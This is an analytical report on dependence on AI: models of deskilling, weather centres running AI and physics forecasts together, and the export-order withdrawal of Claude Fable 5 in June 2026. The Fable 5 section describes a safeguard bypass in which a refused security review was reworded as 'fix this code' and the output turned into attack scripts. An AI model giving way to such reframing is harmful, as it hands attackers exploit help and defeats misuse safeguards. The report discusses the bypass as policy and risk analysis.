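For colonoscopy, a relative fall of 21% in detection over 12 weeks gives a rate of 0.02 a week. A formula with one unknown will match any single decline, so the match is not evidence for the model. The calculation also attributes the whole fall in the Polish study to lost skill, which the study's investigators do not claim. It treats the Turkish pupils' lower exam marks as forgetting, although the pupils were practising topics they had just been taught. For aviation, it treats 38% of pilots failing a test as a 38% loss of capability.

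A larger test used 102 average mathematics scores from 15 countries in the OECD's PISA tests of 15-year-olds, with internet use as a proxy for delegation. The model accounted for 95% of the variation with three parameters, while simpler curves fitted slightly better but needed 16 or 30 parameters. This result is more impressive than the earlier one, though many other things changed in schools between 2003 and 2022. More importantly, the test used only the capability equation and took delegation as given. The threshold comes from the feedback between the two equations, which has not been tested against data. Park and colleagues acknowledge that current evidence supports their decay rates but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis.

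Their simulations of compulsory practice are still useful. With *K* at 0.9, one AI-free day in five raised final capability from 0.16 to 0.31. They present this as a 92% gain, but it still leaves people with less than a third of full capability. Keeping about half of full capability took two AI-free days in five.

### Staying because AI is cheaper

A firm may also keep using AI because it costs less. Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, model a firm that gives each task to a person or an AI system, whichever costs less after allowing for risks such as errors, regulatory breaches and reputational damage. They assume that the cost of more capable AI rises no faster than the cost of more skilled people. A supplier can also spread the cost of training a system over all its uses. If training costs £1 million, the cost per use is £10,000 over 100 uses and £100 over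 10,000 uses.

While AI remains cheaper by this measure, the firm has no reason to give the work back to people, even if switching would cost almost nothing. This result follows from the assumption about costs and doesn't depend on people losing skills. The situation also differs from Lambiotte's, in which AI users are stuck with something worse than they had before. This firm is satisfied with AI and would switch back if it became more expensive than people.

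In practice, the reversal may be harder than a comparison of wages suggests. Once the firm has gone ten years without practice, its cost of using people includes recruiting them, training them and their mistakes in the meantime. A firm that leaves out these costs will overestimate how easily it can reverse its choice. Banerjee and Singh call their cost assumption a premise, not a universal fact, and they aim to find the cheapest allocation, not to predict what firms will do.

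### Delegation may teach something else

The main versions of these models treat skill as a single number, though Park and colleagues also tried one with two skills. In that version, people who delegated one skill could spend the time they saved on the other, which raised their overall capability slightly until AI could do both. Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, objects that people have several skills, which don't necessarily improve or decline together. Someone who delegates a task gets less practice at doing it but may get better at supervising it. Doing the work themselves at first can also teach people where the AI goes wrong, so they can safely delegate more later.

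This is plausible for people who learned the job before using AI and who find out when the AI was wrong. Evidence on beginners suggests the opposite. Software developers who learned a new library with AI did worse than the others, most of all at finding faults in code.

Heydari constructs a case in which two groups learn in different ways and both end up 68% accurate without AI, but one group is better at the cases the AI gets wrong. The best way to divide the work therefore differs between the groups. Knowing the AI's weak spots may help people contest it more than a higher overall score would.

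Heydari also points out that measuring the value of AI by the improvement it brings can mislead. If staff performance falls from 80 to 70 points without AI and from 90 to 85 with it, the improvement grows from 10 points to 15 although the work has got worse. A manager who saw only the improvement would conclude that the system was becoming more valuable.

### What would tell the models apart

The models disagree about things that an experiment could observe.

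| Change | Lambiotte | Park and colleagues | Banerjee and Singh |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's advantage returns to its old level after a long temporary rise | Reliance can persist | Reliance persists if people have fully delegated | Work goes back if people are cheaper again |
| AI becomes almost worthless | People go back | People who have fully delegated stay | Work goes back |
| People can relearn faster | Going back becomes easier | Full delegation remains stable | Work goes back only if people become cheaper than AI |

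Researchers have mostly measured how people perform without AI shortly after using it. There is little data on what matters most for reversibility, which is how quickly professionals relearn after long reliance, how often they reconsider their way of working, and how much their colleagues' results sway them. The Norwegian endoscopists who stopped using AI showed no clear loss, so their results cannot be used to estimate how long recovery takes.

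An employer or supplier could test this by giving randomly chosen teams free AI for periods of one month to a year and then charging the full price. If Lambiotte is right, teams with short trials should mostly go back to working without it and teams with long trials should mostly keep it, with a fairly sharp threshold between the two. The test would have to measure unaided skill throughout, because teams also keep a product out of habit or because their files are in it, and a team that keeps the AI while its unaided work is as good as ever is not in a skill trap.

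Frigerio and colleagues make a prediction that can be tested with only records of AI use and regular skill tests. Suppose an unpractised skill halves every two months and people switch between using AI and working without it about once a year in each direction. Non-users should then be ahead of users by about two thirds of the skill that permanent reliance would eventually destroy. A single survey could not confirm this, since more skilled people may have avoided AI from the start.

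To find out whether people have lost a skill or just stopped trying, Heydari suggests testing everyone's ability under standard conditions and paying a random half of them more to check the AI's work. If the extra pay quickly gets people checking again, they still had the skill. If it doesn't, the organisation probably needs to retrain them, and measuring how long that takes would give the relearning speed that Lambiotte's threshold depends on.

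## Weather forecasting: AI models run beside physics models

An organisation can go back to an old method much more easily if it never stopped using it. Weather forecasting is probably the best current example. On many measures AI models now outperform the physics-based models that forecasters have used for decades, yet the big forecasting centres still run both kinds every day. Forecasters therefore have a fallback and can constantly compare the two methods. The physics-based systems also prepare data that the AI models need.

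### Two ways to make a forecast

Both methods begin with an estimate of the current state of the whole atmosphere, called the *analysis*. A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and gives each cell a temperature, pressure, humidity and wind. It then solves equations for motion and heat to calculate how these values will change over the next few minutes, and repeats the calculation until it reaches the end of the forecast. The main European and American models take hours on powerful supercomputers, according to *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025).

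An AI model learns from past analyses instead of solving these equations. Lang and Magnusson (2025), in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, explain that such models learn to predict each analysis from the one before it. In training, a model might receive the analysis for noon one day in 1995 and predict the one for 6 pm. The training software measures the error, adjusts the model slightly to reduce it, and repeats this over decades of data. To make a forecast, the model predicts six hours ahead from today's analysis, then uses that prediction to predict the next six hours. A 15-day forecast takes 60 such steps. Google's model produces a forecast of that length in less than a minute on a specialised chip, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026).

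With either method, a centre can make one forecast or an *ensemble*, which is a set of forecasts with slight variations. If 20 of 50 forecasts show a storm making landfall in Florida, the chance is roughly 40%. Large ensembles are possible when each forecast takes little computing power, and Google increased its ensembles from 50 forecasts per cyclone in 2025 to 1,000 in 2026.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation, runs both AI and physics-based models. ECMWF (2025) estimates that its AI model uses about 1,000 times less energy to make a forecast than its physics-based model. That figure excludes the energy used to prepare the analysis, which both methods need. If, for example, the analysis took 40 units of energy and the physics-based forecast took another 60, switching to AI would cut the total from 100 to just over 40.

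### The European centre's two systems

On 25 February 2025, ECMWF put its AI model, the AIFS, into operation beside its physics-based model, the IFS. An ensemble version, which produces 51 forecasts in each run, followed on 1 July (ECMWF 2025). For both versions, ECMWF reported gains of up to 20% over the best physics-based models, including for tropical cyclone tracks and surface temperature.

The AIFS uses a fairly coarse grid, with points about 28 km apart, and in 2025 it was very bad at predicting hurricane strength. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) describes its strength forecasts as worse than a guess from past averages. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction that cut these errors to a third in tests on 2025 storms, but so far it applies only to the single forecast, not the ensemble.

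Keeping the IFS does not do much to cover this weakness. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) measures a model's skill as

100 × (baseline error − model error) ÷ baseline error,

where the baseline is a simple statistical forecast from past storms and the current storm's recent behaviour. In Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues' *Forecast Verification Report* (2026), the European physics model's two-day forecasts of Atlantic wind speed had an average error of 24.3 knots in 2025, against 22.9 for the baseline. That is a skill of −6%. The physics models that do help with hurricane strength are regional ones built for the purpose.

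In May 2026 ECMWF announced that it was upgrading its AI model, the AIFS, and its physics model, the IFS, together. The second version of the AIFS adds waves, snow cover and more of the stratosphere, so fewer things can be forecast only by the physics model. ECMWF said it timed the release to match the new IFS so that the AIFS would be compatible with the latest analysis and benefit from its improvements.

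### Google's model at the hurricane centre

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecasts the position and wind speed of each tropical storm every six hours, up to five days ahead. Its forecasters look at many models and then write their own forecast. In late June 2025, they began using AI models, including one from Google DeepMind, in operations.

After each season the NHC compares the forecasts with its "best track", a record of each storm that its specialists prepare afterwards. It compares models only on the same set of forecasts, and includes only models that were available at least two thirds of the time. This is a good way to run models in parallel, because a model that is often late or missing can't score well on the basis of a few forecasts. The table gives average errors for 2025, in nautical miles for position and knots for wind speed.

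| | NHC's official forecast | Google's AI model | European physics model | US regional hurricane model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic position, 3 days | 81.4 | 66.5 | 102.7 | 107.1 |
| Atlantic position, 5 days | 168.5 | 173.1 | 174.5 | 180.2 |
| Eastern Pacific position, 3 days | 52.6 | 45.3 | 71.0 | 85.4 |
| Eastern Pacific position, 5 days | 111.9 | 87.3 | 136.1 | 163.1 |
| Atlantic wind speed, 3 days | 14.6 | 14.6 | 29.6 | 16.2 |
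| Atlantic wind speed, 5 days | 20.4 | 21.9 | 35.3 | 21.8 |
| Eastern Pacific wind speed, 3 days | 10.5 | 12.9 | 20.3 | 13.8 |
| Eastern Pacific wind speed, 5 days | 14.2 | 16.7 | 26.0 | 12.0 |

Google's model was clearly the best single model for position. Its three-day error in the Atlantic was 18% lower than the official forecast's, a difference that Cangialosi and colleagues understate with the word "slightly". It was much less dominant on wind speed, where the forecasters matched or beat it in most cases and the regional physics model did best at five days in the eastern Pacific. The five-day figures come from only 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific. Google's model was missing at the start of the season, so the comparison leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five Pacific ones.

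Google DeepMind claims, based on storms from 2023 and 2024, that its model gives forecasters an extra day of lead time. The National Hurricane Center's figures partly support this. In the Atlantic, the Google model's three-day error was about the same as the European physics model's two-day error (65.2 nautical miles), but at five days the two models' errors were almost equal.

The official forecast isn't fully independent of Google's model, since forecasters could see the model's output when they wrote it. The model's skill also comes partly from specialists' work. The NHC's director, Michael Brennan, told KSL in *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* that the NHC had helped Google train the model on the centre's best tracks, which specialists produce by going back over each storm by hand. He thinks this is one reason the model predicts storm strength better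 than earlier AI models did.

In October 2025, when Hurricane Melissa was still a Category 1 storm, the model gave NHC forecasters the confidence to predict that it would reach Category 5. The NHC had never made such a forecast for a Category 1 storm. Melissa struck Jamaica about three days later. Freedman reported that Google and the NHC's science officer, Wallace Hogsett, warned against judging a model by one storm.

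Only unofficial figures are available for 2026 so far. Local 10 reported that James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, found that Google's five-day position error up to 6 September was as much as 30% lower than the official forecast's across the Atlantic and Pacific. The two were about equally accurate on wind speed. HCCA, an NHC forecast that combines several models and corrects for their recent biases, beat both.

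In early October 2026, the NHC kept its forecasts for Hurricane Isaias close to Google's model from the start, although many physics models disagreed. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (KJZZ, 2026) reported that conventional models first pointed towards south-eastern Louisiana, but Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, as Google's model had predicted. The NHC forecast the storm's strength better than Google's model did. Isaias was the Atlantic's only hurricane that year, according to *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (Commander, 2026), so the Atlantic figures for 2026 will provide little evidence about hurricanes.

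The NHC also wants its forecasts to be steady. A forecast that swings back and forth every six hours is hard to use for planning an evacuation, so forecasters give up some accuracy to avoid this. For Isaias, Brennan found the AI models steadier than the physics models. For Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September, Google's track forecasts had the smallest errors overall but shifted far more than the NHC's. Franklin thought the NHC had settled on the right track sooner.

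### On whose terms

Google runs the model and, under a research agreement, supplies forecasts in near real time and hosts a website for viewing them. NOAA, the NHC's parent agency, supplies data and evaluates the models. NOAA's announcement outlines the agreement but does not mention a guaranteed level of service or a notice period.

Google's terms for the general public offer much less than a weather agency would want. The *GDM Real-Time Weather Forecasting Experimental Data Terms of Use* (Google, 2025) let the company change or discontinue the data at its sole discretion, committed it only to trying to give reasonable notice, and limited its total liability to $500. The NHC has a separate agreement, which may well be better. The NHC would need to know whether it is, because losing the feed would now also weaken some of the blends that its forecasters rely on. It added Google's model to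 those blends in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

Even so, the NHC could replace Google fairly easily. NOAA reports that the NHC already uses AI models from ECMWF and the US National Weather Service, and that NOAA has a research agreement with a second private developer. In August 2026 Google also published the code and trained weights of WeatherNext 2 and its cyclone models, so NOAA could run those itself. The newest version, WeatherNext 3, is not among the models that Google lists as open, so an agency that fell back on the published ones could keep forecasting with them but would lose some accuracy.

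### What the AI models take from physics

Nobody measures the whole atmosphere. Weather stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites leave large gaps, and a forecasting centre fills them with its model. It takes a short forecast from the previous analysis and corrects it towards the new observations. For a single temperature the correction is

analysis = forecast + *K* × (observation − forecast), with *K* = *f*² ÷ (*f*² + *o*²),

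where *f* is the typical error of the forecast and *o* that of the instrument. If the short forecast gives 20°C with a typical error of 2 degrees, and a thermometer reads 23°C with a typical error of 1 degree, *K* is 0.8 and the analysis is 22.4°C. Where there is no instrument nearby, the analysis is mostly the physics model's forecast. A real system does this for millions of values together, so that a reading in one place also corrects its surroundings.

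A *reanalysis* applies the same procedure to old observations, using one modern system throughout. ECMWF reports that it trained the AIFS on its own reanalysis, ERA5, for 1979 to 2022, and then fine-tuned it on the IFS's analyses for 2016 to 2022. The AIFS also starts every forecast from the current IFS analysis. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) notes that AI weather models mostly depend on ERA5 and the IFS analysis for both training and forecasting.

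AI models now predict next week's weather more accurately than physics models do, but they still rely on physics models to estimate the current state of the atmosphere. Comparisons of forecast accuracy don't measure this contribution, so a manager who used one to choose between the two systems could stop funding the physics model and cut off the AI model's supply of data.

### What would fail first

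A centre could safely stop its long physics-based forecasts and keep only the short ones that go into the analysis. The AI model would run as before. The centre would first lose the ability to compare forecasts, since nobody would have a second five-day forecast to check the AI's against.

If the centre retired the physics model, within about six hours the next AI forecast would have no fresh analysis to start from. It could start from the last one, but after a day, a forecast for three days ahead would be a four-day forecast from the old analysis. In the NHC's figures for the Atlantic in 2025, the average track error of Google's AI model was 66.5 nautical miles at three days and 111.7 at four. The European physics model's three-day error was 102.7, so a day without a new analysis could erase the AI model's entire lead. Forecasters could reduce the added error by shifting the old track to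 the storm's current position, as the NHC already does with models that arrive late.

They could also start the AI model from another centre's analysis, though it would presumably be less accurate because the developers tuned it to ECMWF's analysis. This option works only while other centres keep their physics models, so it would fail if every centre relied on another to keep one.

Other losses would take years to appear. Forecasting centres would no longer produce reanalyses in the present way, so developers would train later models on an ageing record of a changing climate. Fewer people would also know how to build a physics model. These losses are easy to overlook because the daily forecasts would still be good. Research may remove the problem. ECMWF scientists have built an experimental model, GraphDOP, that learns and forecasts directly from observations. Until something like it works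 as well as the present models, the AI system will depend on the physics model.

### Forecasting what has never happened

The most common argument for keeping physics models has become much weaker during 2026. The argument is that an AI model learns from the past and may fail when the weather breaks records, whereas the equations of motion in a physics model still apply.

Some of the evidence that physics models predict weather records better than AI models came from the way researchers graded single forecasts. Suppose there is a 10% chance of 41°C next Friday, which would be a record, and a 90% chance of 36°C. An AI model trained to minimise squared error predicts the average, 36.5°C, so it never predicts a record. A physics model simulates one possible course of the weather. Suppose it predicts 41°C one time in ten and 36°C otherwise, and is right about records only by luck. If researchers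 grade only the days when a record was set, the physics model looks better because it predicted some of those records. Over all days, its average squared error is 4.5, twice the AI model's 2.25.

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds much the same in real forecasts. ECMWF's physics model predicted record-breaking weather far more often than AI models did. It did better when the researchers looked only at extremes that occurred, while AI models generally did better when false alarms counted more heavily than misses. The forecasts were similarly informative. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), which adjusts for such differences, finds that AI forecasts were more informative in most settings, including for record-breaking weather.

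An ensemble avoids the problem, because in the example about five forecasts out of 50 would show 41°C. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on extreme heat over land. The AI ensembles were better in every region and at every lead time tested, including for record-breaking heat, and weather station readings confirmed the result. *Beyond the record* (2026) reports similar results for most of the variables it covers.

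These studies are new, and local records are a fairly mild test of how AI models handle unprecedented weather. A temperature that breaks the record in London may be ordinary in Madrid, and a global model was trained on data from both. It is still unclear how well AI models forecast weather with no close parallel anywhere in their training data. There are few such cases to test on, so keeping a physics model is a sensible precaution, but nobody can say how much protection it gives.

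### Is it worth paying for both?

A better argument for keeping both is that they make different mistakes. Hogsett calls them "highly complementary" for this reason in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*. The value of this can be estimated. If the better model has a typical error *a*, the worse one *b*, and the correlation between their errors is *r*, then adding the worse model to a blend helps as long as

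*r* < *a* ÷ *b*.

For three-day Atlantic forecasts, the ratio of the Google model's error to the European physics model's error (*a* ÷ *b*) is 0.65. If the correlation between their errors were 0.3, the best blend would give the physics model about 22% of the weight and reduce the error from 66.5 to about 62.5 nautical miles. That 6% reduction is worth having when a city may need to evacuate, but it does not obviously justify the cost of a supercomputer, and it would shrink if the AI model improved further.

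The second model is probably more useful for contesting the first. Meteorologists can't yet say why Google's model gets a forecast right or wrong, and Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told KJZZ that this makes them "a little uncomfortable". When two models that work in different ways disagree, forecasters at least know which forecasts to examine more closely. They still have to decide which model to believe, and for Isaias they rightly chose the AI.

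That success could weaken the arrangement. If forecasters follow the AI model whenever the two disagree, the physics model still runs but no longer affects the forecast, and its budget becomes harder to justify each year. The NHC could watch for this by counting, from records it already keeps, how often its forecasters depart from Google's model and how often they are right to do so.

Money spent on running both AI and physics models could be used elsewhere. Developers can update an AI model in weeks or months, but they update physics models once a year at best, and better observations would help both. This is a fair argument for making fewer or coarser long-range physics forecasts, but not for cutting back the short physics forecasts used to produce the analysis, which AI models also need.

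### Countries that use someone else's forecast

Most countries have never run a global weather model and depend on a few foreign centres, so AI did not create this dependence and may even reduce it. A weather service with modest computers can now run Google's published models itself, and no supplier can switch off a copy the service already has. Google also offers a small version that runs on a single chip in a free online notebook.

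Relying on Google's live forecasts is riskier. Google's public terms of June 2025 excluded residents of Japan, South Korea, Indonesia and several countries under sanctions. Japan has its own global model, but many countries in the path of cyclones do not. Google now tells users never to rely on its forecasts as their sole source and to defer to their national weather service. That is good advice for a household, but a small weather service with no other source would be deferring to itself.

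Even a service that runs its own copy of the model depends on another centre for the analysis that each forecast starts from. It needs a new analysis several times a day, and only a handful of centres make one. The service could prepare for losing access by arranging to use a second centre's analysis and running the model from it a few days each month. This would take few resources and would show how much accuracy the service stood to lose.

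## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

A weather service can keep its own copy of Google's published models. But most organisations use the leading general-purpose AI models only over the internet, on computers they do not control. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 worked this way. Its users lost access in June 2026, three days after its launch, because of a US government order, and did not get it back until July.

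### From launch to restoration

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, together with Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, especially hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

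At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), Lutnick wrote that "until further notice" the company needed a licence to export either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The same day, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was disabling both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

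Americans lost access too, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet connection roughly shows where a user is, but the order also covered foreigners inside the United States.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), it allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to its own foreign staff and to the organisations on an attached list, including their foreign employees. The restrictions on Fable 5 did not change. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day.

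| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Anthropic's other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Public | Selected partners | Available |
| 12 to 26 June | Nobody | Nobody | Available |
| 26 to 30 June | Nobody | Approved US organisations | Available |
| From 1 July | Public | Approved US organisations, with wider access under discussion | Available |

### The government's reasons

The letter had two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule about exports that might reach foreign military-intelligence services.

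The immediate cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which relays reporting by Politico, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with the White House on 11 June and that officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A White House official called the export controls "a last resort".

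David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, alleged that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the risk and refused to fix it, according to Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. The article also cited one unnamed source who gave a further reason for the order, saying the White House suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. That would explain why the order covered both models, but Semafor could not establish which group it was or how the White House knew.

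Anthropic says the technique was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. In its own tests, several less capable models found the same software vulnerabilities. The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to demonstrate an attack on one of them, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who runs the security company Luta Security and read the Amazon report, partly supports it. Zvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3* quotes her as saying that Fable 5 refused to review code for security problems but complied when the researchers asked it to "fix this code". She said they then turned the output into test scripts through several manual steps.

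The bypass looks minor on the public evidence, but the government may have known more than it disclosed. Even Zvi, who thought there had been no real jailbreak, believed Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down.

The order's legal basis is also doubtful. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department issued three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests its supporters think the department lacks that power now. In a letter of 18 June, members of Congress asked the department to confirm its authority (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). A court might eventually limit such orders. But this one took effect within hours, and customers could not read it until Bloomberg published it four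 days later, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog.

### Why accuracy was no protection

Fable 5 became unavailable to customers on 12 June, though nothing suggests that its answers had become less accurate. Customers could not prevent the loss because they had no sovereign control over the model. Anthropic had the technical means to keep it running but was no longer legally allowed to.

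The weak safeguard could count as a reliability failure, since it let through a request that it should have blocked. But it did not make users' contract summaries or code worse, and more accurate answers would not have prevented the order. Greater capability may even have made the order more likely. Officials worried about Fable 5 because the underlying model was so good at finding flaws in software, and they would hardly have restricted a mediocre one. For the most advanced models, the improvements that make an organisation want to rely on a system may also increase the risk of losing it.

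Service-level agreements offered customers little help. Suppliers of online services often promise a level of uptime, such as 99.9%, and give customers a credit if they miss it. That target allows just under nine hours of downtime a year, so an 18-day outage uses up about 49 years' allowance. But such agreements usually exclude events outside the supplier's control, including government orders, and a credit normally covers part of the bill and none of the customer's other losses. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), of the University of Surrey, conclude in *Sovereign by necessity* that customers usually had no contractual remedy. Anthropic's servers were working normally, and Woodward and Rogoyski add that existing methods for managing supplier risk had overlooked this kind of event because they looked for failures by the supplier.

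Customers who used the model through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time as Anthropic's direct customers, because the order applied to Anthropic however customers bought the model. They may also have waited longer to get it back, since Anthropic restored its own services first and promised to re-enable access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft "as quickly as possible".

Fable 5 was slightly different when it returned. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice, and Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, answers instead. A software company that had tested Fable 5 in its first three days would therefore have needed to test it again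 in July.

### What customers lost

For most customers the obvious fallback was another Anthropic model, such as Opus 4.8. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so many could presumably go back to whatever they had used the week before. Anthropic apologised for the disruption, but in its statements of 12 and 30 June it did not say how many customers had switched to other models, estimate their losses or mention refunds.

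Woodward and Rogoyski cite a research note by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, for the claim that businesses with the models in their production workflows "stopped mid-task". They do not name any of these businesses or estimate how many there were.

One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the US government on 23 June. The American company makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers in Canada. In its complaint, quoted in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called "integral" to building and running its platform. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that Legion described the harm as "immediate, irreparable and existential".

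These are allegations, and their wording has a legal purpose, because a court will not normally suspend a government order before trial unless the claimant can show irreparable harm. Legion had managed without Fable 5 until 9 June and could still use Anthropic's other models. It probably lost some development time and some ground to competitors, but it is hard to believe that three days' use had made its survival depend on one model.

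Other descriptions of the damage are commentary. Zvi wrote that each day without Fable 5 harmed American productivity and cyber defences, but he did not measure either effect. He also quoted Camille Stewart Gloster, a cybersecurity adviser, who expected the shutdown to cut short companies' experiments with Mythos. That loss is more plausible than the ones Zvi described, because selected companies had been using an earlier version of Mythos since April to find weaknesses in their own software.

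Customers also had to plan without knowing how long the shutdown would last. In mid-June, according to Zvi, prediction markets put the chance that Fable 5 would be back by 1 July at about 55%. Companies might have postponed some work if they had expected to wait 18 days, but with nearly even odds of a longer wait, they had to decide whether to pay for a move that might soon prove unnecessary.

*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised companies to consider whether they need controls that check the nationality of their AI users. If suppliers and customers had records of users' nationality, a similar order might not require a shutdown for everyone. Foreign staff would still lose access, and some employers would face legal problems if they treated staff differently by nationality.

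### What three days can show

The case is strong evidence that a government can revoke access to a leading AI model within hours, including for its own citizens and its allies. It provides little evidence about how losing a model affects an organisation that depends on it, because three days is too short for staff to lose a skill, for managers to dismiss the people who previously did the work, or for most companies to rebuild their systems around Fable 5. The removal of a deeply embedded model, as at the Pentagon, is a much better test of dependence.

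It also does not show that customers could replace Anthropic. Those who moved to Opus 4.8 stayed with the same supplier, on the same kind of contract and under the same government. They could do this only because the order covered just two of Anthropic's model lines. If it had covered all of them, customers would have needed a new supplier, new testing and perhaps new security approvals. A company that had little trouble in June may therefore overestimate how well it is protected.

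The episode could also be a one-off. The government reversed the order in less than three weeks, and American AI companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, so they will press the government not to do this again. Woodward and Rogoyski answer that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works. Some evidence supports them. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI called this a short-term step, and it was much less severe than a second shutdown, but it shows that the government influenced access to more than one company's models.

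Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny access to GPS in a crisis, and that possibility was enough for Europe to build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Europe could afford to do this because a navigation system stays useful for many years. A leading AI model falls behind within months, and Woodward and Rogoyski think only the United States and China have a realistic chance of keeping up.

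### Two suppliers and a stored model

Instead, they recommend that organisations use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries, and keep an *open-weight* model as a fallback. A model's weights are the numbers learned in training. When a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can run the model without the developer's help. Woodward and Rogoyski want organisations to store the weights locally, have enough computing power to use them, and regularly practise switching over. They also advise seeking contracts with notice and transition periods, where suppliers will agree to them. The law already requires some banks to write exit plans.

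A second supplier helps most when it is unlikely to fail at the same time as the first. Suppose, using invented figures, that each has a 5% chance of a long withdrawal in any year. If the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing both in the same year is 0.25%, or 1 in 400. If half of each supplier's risk comes from government orders that would cover both, the chance of losing both rises to about 2.5%, or 1 in 40. Two American suppliers therefore protect well against a bankruptcy or a technical fault, but much less well against US government orders.

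The advice about different countries is hard to follow because, in practice, the models come from the United States and China, and many Western organisations will not send confidential data to a service in China. An organisation can avoid that problem by running a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers, although doubts about how the developer trained it remain.

It also needs a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Storing them at one byte each would fill 28 specialised processors with 100 gigabytes of memory each, leaving no memory for computation. Moonshot recommends at least 64 processors. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a cluster of 100,000 processors at $3 billion to $5 billion, and at that rate 64 would cost about $2 million to $3 million. The two also estimate a cost of tens to low hundreds of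 millions of dollars for a whole country's government and critical services.

Spread over four years, 64 processors cost between $0.5 million and $0.8 million a year, excluding electricity and staff. A company that expected to lose its AI for 18 days once every five years would lose an average of 3.6 days a year. The hardware would pay for itself only if each day without AI cost the company more than about $130,000 to $220,000. This assumes the company has no cheaper fallback. Most customers had one in June 2026, so a stored model would have saved them very little. A stored model would be useful mainly in the rarer case where customers lost access to every hosted model they could use. A smaller open-weight model may be enough for that, and a company that uses its own hardware for everyday work can recover part of the cost.

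The fallback would also be weaker than the models it replaced, at least for difficult technical work. Woodward and Rogoyski report a joint British and American government assessment from July 2026 that compared Kimi K3 on hacking tasks with the leading closed models, whose developers keep the weights private.

| | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit tasks (out of 41) in which the model could run any code it liked | 0 | 20 on average |
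| Average progress through a 32-step simulated attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The assessors had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got this performance from them. The public version of Fable 5 would have refused much of this work. The results are also little guide to tasks such as summarising documents, for which Kimi K3 may be a good substitute. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that much routine security work, such as sorting through logs, does not need the best model. The gap is also changing quickly. On the exploit benchmark as a whole, the previous best open-weight model had scored 24% and Kimi K3 scored 32%.

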